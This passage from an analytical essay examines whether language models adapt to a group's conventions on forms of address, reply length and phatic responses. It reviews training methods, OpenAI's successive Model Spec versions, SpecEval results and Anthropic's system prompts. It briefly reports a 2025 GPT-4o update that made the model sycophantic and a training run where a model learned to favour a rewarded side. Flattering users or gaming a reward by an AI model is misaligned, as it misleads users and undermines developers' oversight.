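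Sorensen and colleagues instead changed the examples used in post-training. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, gives a base model a description of a task followed by many examples in random order, and trains it to predict each output. On tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other, though accuracy mostly stayed the same. Starting from the instruction-tuned version worked nearly as well, which again suggests that a model can recover this kind of adaptability after post-training. However, the models did worse than ordinary tuned models on general tests and often failed to obey requests such as "In five words". They might therefore follow a group's example of brevity but ignore a member who asks for a short answer.

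Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each side of a value should appear by default. During training, an LLM judge rates the model's answers, and the objective penalises the model when their overall mix departs from the target. In two preliminary runs, the mix moved closer to the target on one value, while the model learned to favour the rewarded side of another. For forms of address, this method could stop a model from dropping titles altogether in favour of first names. However, the penalty applies to answers pooled across many prompts, so a model could meet a target of half first names and half titles while using the wrong form in every chat.

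Castillo and colleagues start earlier, with pretraining. They divided documents into segments and labelled each one with features of its content, which they derived from another model's activations and sorted into 844 groups. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate encoder that reads these labels. The part that writes text can use the encoder's output but can't alter it. They explain the purpose with this equation, in which f is the kind of text:

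p(next word | text so far) = Σ_f p(next word | text so far, f) · p(f | text so far)

An ordinary model has to infer f from the text. A dozen surnames make a formal chat more probable, which in turn makes "Mrs Adeyemi" more probable. If the developer supplies f through the encoder, the model no longer has to infer it.

Castillo and colleagues steered Mancelle-3B to bring 100 concepts into its replies, which an LLM judge scored. The separate channel steered more strongly than prompting Pythia, a model of similar size, or applying other methods to it after training, but a version of Pythia they trained to follow steering prompts did better still. The channel was about as effective as prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but Mancelle-3B's replies were worse overall. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6 for Pythia and 57.0 for Qwen. The researchers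 attribute its lower score than Pythia's to repeating the training data nearly ten times.

The channel also resisted hostile text meant to cancel its effect better than prompting did. That is useful against attackers, but it could make it harder for the assistant to follow local norms. If the housing association's software supplier set the channel to "friendly and informal", the surnames in the chat would probably influence the assistant less than they would an ordinary model. When no one sets the channel, Mancelle-3B predicts its own labels from the preceding text, so it might still adapt to a formal chat, but the experiments on named concepts don't test this.

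## What developers specify and what their products do

The training experiments show how a default could form, but not whether developers intended it. If a developer chose a habit deliberately, a model that keeps to it is working as planned. The best evidence of what developers intend is the guidance they publish. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published successive versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI cautions that its models don't yet fully follow it.

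### A professional tone by default

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to use a professional tone by default. They should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, without assuming familiarity, and write replies that a user could show to a teacher or a doctor.

OpenAI gives two examples of when the tone should change. If a user writes "Hello.", it approves of "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and rejects "Yo! What's up?" If the user writes "yooooooooo", it reverses both verdicts. The examples resemble a small opposing-norm pair, but they are an easy test because the model only has to match the message it is answering. When Mrs Adeyemi asks about the inspector, by contrast, the model has to look to earlier messages for evidence that it should use her title.

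OpenAI also ranked its rules by what can override them. Context alone can override a "guideline", but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. The rule on tone was a guideline, so a dozen surnames should have been enough context for the assistant to write "Mrs Adeyemi".

OpenAI's rule doesn't mention names, and many colleagues in English-speaking offices call each other by first name. OpenAI also described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" when it announced an earlier version, and some people would consider a first name warm. The rule therefore doesn't exclude "Margaret" when a chat shows no convention, but the one-in-three failure rate that SCENE found in formal chats conflicts with a professional default. However, the two models that adapted best in SCENE came from Anthropic and Google, which never agreed to follow OpenAI's rules.

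OpenAI placed two rules that affect phatic replies, "Be interesting and interested" and "Be curious", at the user level. In one example, it marked a correct answer about small yellow birds as a violation because the answer was too transactional. Read literally, the rules and their ranking meant that a group couldn't make the model show less interest just by setting an example. An assistant that commented on the minutes while everyone else left a thumbs-up could have been following its rules. But OpenAI also told its models to respect the spirit of instructions, and a sensible reading of that would allow the thumbs-up.

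Elsewhere OpenAI restricted adaptation. In voice conversations, a model should not change its accent unless asked, so a question about Mount Everest should not produce a Nepalese accent. If a video shows a user in traditional dress asking for recipes, the model should not guess the cuisine from the clothes. These rules address the same worry about false assumptions that some participants in Lucy and colleagues' study had.

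### How much elaboration OpenAI intended

In its 2025 guidance on length, OpenAI said it wanted models to give thorough, detailed and educational answers, and to produce complete work that people could use immediately. It also wanted them to avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money. Answers were supposed to be longer for complicated topics and shorter for casual chat and simple factual questions.

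OpenAI intends some of what YapBench counts as excess. In OpenAI's own example, a model asked for the capital of France should reply, "Paris is the capital of France." This is 26 characters longer than "Paris", so it would score 26 if "Paris" were the baseline. On single facts, gpt-5's median score was below 26 and gpt-5.2's was above it. OpenAI also marked a bare figure as a violation when the question was how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, because the estimate lacked an explanation.

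OpenAI's rules for closing a conversation also called for more than a token reply when a user said thank you without signing off. The approved reply was "No problem. Anything else I can help you with?" If the user said "Talk to you later!", the same offer broke the rules, and the model was supposed to just say goodbye. The closest example to a phatic reply was in the rules for voice, where OpenAI approved of answering a user who mentioned being out walking the dog with "Nice! I hope your dog's having a great day."

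These examples don't justify replies as long as those YapBench found for unclear messages. OpenAI's approved answer to "Hello." is 34 characters long, and gpt-5.2's median excess was more than five times that. A message saying "help" may deserve a longer answer than a greeting, but hardly one that much longer. OpenAI has since treated length as a fault to correct. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) promised that a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant would bring more natural everyday conversation and "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

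### Checking models against their rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow developers' published rules. The researchers split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. GPT-4.1 invented scenarios and wrote prompts to test each statement, using a judge's ratings to improve the prompts over several rounds. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, gave them to 16 models, and had LLM judges decide whether each reply followed the statement.

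Ahmed and colleagues' main measure, three-way consistency, compares a developer's model with that developer's rules, using a model from the same developer as judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about a chatbot called Sparrow, so its score is weak evidence of what Google intended for its Gemini models. The scores don't estimate how often models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that would produce both good and bad replies.

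Under OpenAI's rules of April 2025, a refusal should usually be a single sentence with no moralising. In their test, OpenAI's models followed this rule well, but most others did poorly. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's document better overall, yet many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental. OpenAI's preference may have shaped its models' replies, though the test can't show how.

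By October 2025, OpenAI had changed its rule for refusals. Starting with GPT-5, it wanted models to explain briefly why they couldn't answer fully and then give as much safe help as possible. A benchmark that treated short refusals as ideal could have made the new models look worse for doing what OpenAI had asked.

The judges also sometimes applied rules too literally. A rule on preventing imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. A literal judge might similarly penalise a casual reply to a casual user as unprofessional. Ahmed and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so SpecEval doesn't test whether a model picks up a convention over several messages.

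### The October 2026 update

OpenAI changed its approach to style on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

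According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. The update also includes a default to follow relevant social norms and a subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that context can still implicitly override guidelines.

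As written, this guidance favours "Mrs Adeyemi". But a group may have no single preference. If she has privately told ChatGPT to call her Maggie, the assistant has to choose between her stored preference and the committee's convention. Mowshowitz summarises the new advice as using a person's history without overgeneralising from it, which suggests keeping "Maggie" out of the committee's chat. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

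OpenAI kept a stronger default for objectivity. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. A committee could therefore change how the assistant addresses its members without changing what it says about the boiler.

Mowshowitz objects to removing "Be curious" and "Love humanity" as if they were matters of style, and would have given them higher priority. But the removal may help with phatic replies, because the model no longer has a separate rule to be curious that a group would have to override explicitly.

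The update also makes OpenAI's intentions harder to check. Researchers can turn "professional by default" into test prompts fairly easily, but to test whether style matches what people prefer, they first have to find out what those people prefer. The 2025 rules remain useful for interpreting results from models of that period but are a less certain guide to current ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't fully follow the new version either.

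### Anthropic's guidance

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Anthropic has put more specific advice in the system prompts it publishes for its Claude apps. In 2025, it told Claude Opus 4 that replies in casual conversation could be a few sentences long and should not contain lists. It also told the model to use emoji only if the user asked for them or had just used one.

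The rule on emoji explicitly tells the assistant to converge on the other person's style. This suits a private conversation but could fail in the committee's chat, where Mr Kowalski posts the minutes without an emoji and everyone else responds with a thumbs-up. An assistant that looked only at his message would not leave one.

### Settings that replace inference

When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said the model would follow the conversation and decide when to respond. Members could also mention ChatGPT to get a response, and it could react to messages with emoji. These features let ChatGPT give phatic replies, but it still has to infer when the group expects one.

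OpenAI has also offered settings for length and manner. Since GPT-5, developers have been able to set verbosity to low, medium or high, and ChatGPT users can choose a personality such as professional or friendly. Each setting replaces part of what the model would otherwise have to infer:

| Setting | What a person decides | What the model still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A rule, such as "use titles" | When an exception makes sense |
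| Token limit | The maximum length of a reply | How much of that length to use |
| Verbosity | The general level of detail | Which messages need only an acknowledgement |
| Personality | The general manner | Which names this group uses |
| Mention in a group chat | When the model should respond | What kind of response fits |

With verbosity set to low, the assistant might answer "Thursday at ten, Margaret" without adding a paragraph about boiler inspections. The shorter answer would still wrongly use her first name, and a friendly personality could make that mistake more likely.

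Settings are practical when a group knows what it wants and someone is willing to configure the assistant. They don't help with conventions that members follow but have never put into words. And if a model behaves well only after someone has chosen the right setting, that isn't evidence that it can learn from the group.

### Whether a model should keep its own style

In 2025, OpenAI argued for written defaults because it thought that having a model work from general principles each time would be impractical and make its behaviour less predictable. For example, a model asked for code would have to work out whether to explain it or just supply it. A stable default helps a software supplier that tests an assistant before selling it to many housing associations. It may not help the committee, whose members expect titles because everyone in the chat uses them, and who are therefore surprised by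 "Margaret".

Publishing defaults also helps outsiders tell a design choice from a fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that increasingly capable AI needs a clear public framework for its behaviour. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes advantages of such documents for society as well as developers, but notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them. These arguments support openness more than a fixed style, because a developer could just as easily publish a rule that its model should use the group's form of address.

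A recognisable assistant style might also remind people that they are talking to a machine. If the model wrote exactly like Dr Lindgren, a member skimming the chat could mistake its message for a person's. A clear label on the account would prevent this and still let the model call everyone by the right name.

A stable default is easier to defend when the group's norm is harmful. If members routinely mock an absent colleague, a model that treats every repeated behaviour as a convention will join in. This risk is realistic, since Wynn and colleagues' modules often copied habits that the group didn't enforce. A model can also go wrong by responding to approval. In April 2025, as Ahmed and colleagues recount, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec, and OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback.

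A model can refuse to mock someone and still use titles. How far it should adapt depends on what would be lost by adapting. Changing a form of address sacrifices almost nothing, but a shorter answer can sacrifice more, for example if it leaves out a reminder about the key to the boiler room.
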